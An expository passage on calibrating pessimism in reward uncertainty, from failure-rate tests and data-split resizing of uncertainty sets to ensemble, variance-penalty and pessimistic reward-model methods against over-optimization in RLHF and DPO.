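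When some trials fail, 200 trials are enough for a rough judgement of the failure rate. If the true failure rate is 5%, about ten failures are expected. The probability of four or fewer is 2.6%, and the probability of 16 or more is 4.4%. Smaller differences take more trials to detect. If the true rate is 2.5%, about 400 trials are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that it is below 5%.

A low failure rate can have harmless causes. If there is a single hazard with a probability of 4%, a guarantee may fail 4% of the time or never, so no set fails exactly 5% of the time. If the designer added a margin for biased ratings, unbiased simulated designers should produce fewer failures than the target, so the test should include the bias the margin is meant to cover.

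The tester should also record the returns themselves. With a hundred uncertain weights and a credible ellipsoid, the delivery robot does nothing, so its return never falls below the promised 0, but the robot is useless.

She can learn more from the size of the shortfalls than from a count of failures. If she scores them as in the conformal method for returns, she can find the radius that would have been enough for the policies she tested. With 200 trials, a correct normal posterior and a policy fixed in advance, her estimate of this radius should be around 1.645, with a standard error of about 0.15. As with the conformal method, she has to repeat the test if she changes the radius.

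### Checking against held-out human judgements

A simulation can't show whether real people behave like the simulated ones. The tester can check this only with judgements that the robot did not use to build its set. People don't report their reward weights, but they can compare the robot's behaviour with something of known value.

Suppose the robot guarantees a return of 5.36 for policy B, and each delivery has an agreed worth of 1. The tester can ask the designer to choose between a run of B and a run with five deliveries and no unfamiliar ground. If the guarantee holds, B is better by at least 0.36, and under the Bradley–Terry model with temperature 1 she should choose it at least 59% of the time. The probability that she would choose B fewer than 50 times in 100 independent comparisons is then only about 3%, so such a result would count against the guarantee. Comparing B with doing nothing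 would be much less informative, because she would almost always choose B whether it was worth 4 or 7.

This test shares the weaknesses of the original evidence. If photographs taken in good weather made the designer's first ratings too generous, they will make her held-out answers too generous as well. Where possible, she should judge the robot's actual behaviour, including on ground that wasn't in her test maps.

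### Resizing on a second data split

If a set fails a test, the designer can keep its shape and change its size. Hong, Huang and Lam (2017), in *Learning-based Robust Optimization*, give a procedure for random quantities that an analyst can observe:

1. Split the data in two.
2. Use the first part to choose the shape, for example the centre and covariance of an ellipsoid.
3. Calculate the distance of each point in the second part from the centre.
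4. Sort the n distances and use the one at position k as the radius, where k is the smallest rank for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − ε is below k with probability at least 1 − δ.

With probability 1 − δ over the data, the resized set contains at least 1 − ε of the distribution. This guarantee is stronger than that of split conformal prediction, which holds only on average over the data, so the set is somewhat larger. With 200 points and ε = δ = 5%, the radius is the 196th smallest distance, compared with the 191st for conformal prediction.

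The second part must contain at least ln δ/ln(1 − ε) points, which is again 59 when both levels are 5%. This minimum doesn't depend on the dimension of the problem. Hong and colleagues compare it with the scenario approach, which requires 181 samples with 5 decision variables and 2,331 with 100 for the same guarantee.

A set can be large even when few points are needed to size it. For a hundred weights with a normal posterior, a resized ellipsoid still has a radius of at least about 11. The designer can avoid this by choosing a different shape. Hong and colleagues note that the shape may follow a linear objective, which for rewards means a half-space fitted to one policy. The robot chooses the policy with the first part of the data and uses the second part only to position the boundary. With 200 posterior samples in the second part, the boundary lies about 1.96 standard deviations below the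 policy's mean return. Exactly 95% coverage would need only 1.645, and the extra distance makes the designer 95% confident of reaching that coverage despite the limited sample.

Nobody observes draws of the true reward weights. If the designer resizes the set with posterior samples, she corrects sampling error but still relies on the posterior, and if she uses simulated designers instead, she relies on the simulation. Either way, she can use the second part only once because of the selection problem.

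### Tuned pessimism in language-model training

Language model developers usually set the amount of caution by trial and error. They want to prevent over-optimization, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a reward model's score continuing to rise while held-out evaluations or human judgements get worse.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a coefficient c times the variance. The mean gives no protection if one model greatly overrates a response. The lowest score protects the developer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, but Coste and colleagues warn that using it can reduce performance. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*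 (2025) repeats the warning and uses the lowest score and the variance penalty as comparison methods.

The level ε implied by a variance penalty depends on the policy. If the delivery robot uses c = 0.5, the penalty is 8 for policy A and 0.5 for policy B. This corresponds to a radius of 2 and a failure probability of 2.3% for A, but a radius of 0.5 and a failure probability of 31% for B. The coefficient c also depends on the unit of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies their variance by a hundred, so c must be ten times smaller to leave the choice unchanged.

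Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. An opponent may change the distribution of a response's reward but pays β for each unit of KL divergence from the original distribution. The lowest total the opponent can achieve is

−β ln E[exp(−reward/β)].

For large β this approaches the mean, and for small β it approaches the lowest score. If the rewards are normal, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so c = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β that penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, which would leave no extra coefficient to tune. They concede that the two values have different purposes and need not be equal, so the developer still has to decide which β to use here.

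The normal formula can be far too cautious when β is small. Suppose five reward models give a response scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, with a mean of 4.2:

| β | Mean minus variance/(2β) | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.04 | 4.06 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.54 |
| 0.2 | −3.80 | 1.32 |

At β = 0.2, the variance penalty puts the score well below that of the most critical model. Hahami and colleagues also point out that five models estimate the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71%. They still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, and the paper does not test the recommended coefficient experimentally.

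If the opponent instead has a fixed limit κ on the KL divergence, the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation, as it is for an ellipsoid. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that for small κ, the worst-case cost is approximately the mean plus √(2κ) standard deviations. They use simulations to compare several methods for setting κ, but say that choosing between kinds of robust model for general problems is still an open question.

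Experiments show drawbacks both with and without an uncertainty penalty. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), a language model trained to write summaries over-optimised the mean score of an ensemble of reward models. A separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement of the summaries. Adding an uncertainty penalty stopped the over-optimisation and raised the gold score, but the ensemble's own score fell. The paper suggests that the penalty discourages all unfamiliar responses, including good ones.

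Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself pessimistic. Their method, PET, trains the reward model to predict the human comparisons well but give a low score, relative to a reference policy, to the policy that would exploit it. That policy generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A weight on prediction accuracy controls how pessimistic the reward model is. If the weight is too small, the reward model can be pessimistic without matching the human comparisons, and if it is too large, PET behaves like ordinary reward modelling.

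On a standard summarisation dataset, PET raised the chosen summaries' win rate against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a language model on the pessimistic reward without the usual KL penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The model moved far away and still performed about as well as, or better than, models from several current methods. They conclude that the KL penalty is too strict for some good policies and too lenient for some bad ones.

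*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds the caution into direct preference optimization by training several models on parts of the data and using the lowest of their implied rewards. It first centres each model's rewards for a prompt, using responses from the data that model didn't train on. Centring removes a constant that comparisons don't determine and that could otherwise decide which model's reward is lowest.

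A developer can tune any of these methods by training with several coefficients and asking people to judge the results. Too little caution raises the reward model's score while the judgements get worse, and too much keeps the language model so close to its original behaviour that it improves little. Choosing the coefficient with the best judgements maximises average quality on the tested prompts, but it doesn't give a failure probability. The best of ten settings also tends to look better than it is, so the developer needs fresh judgements of the chosen model before promising anything about its quality.
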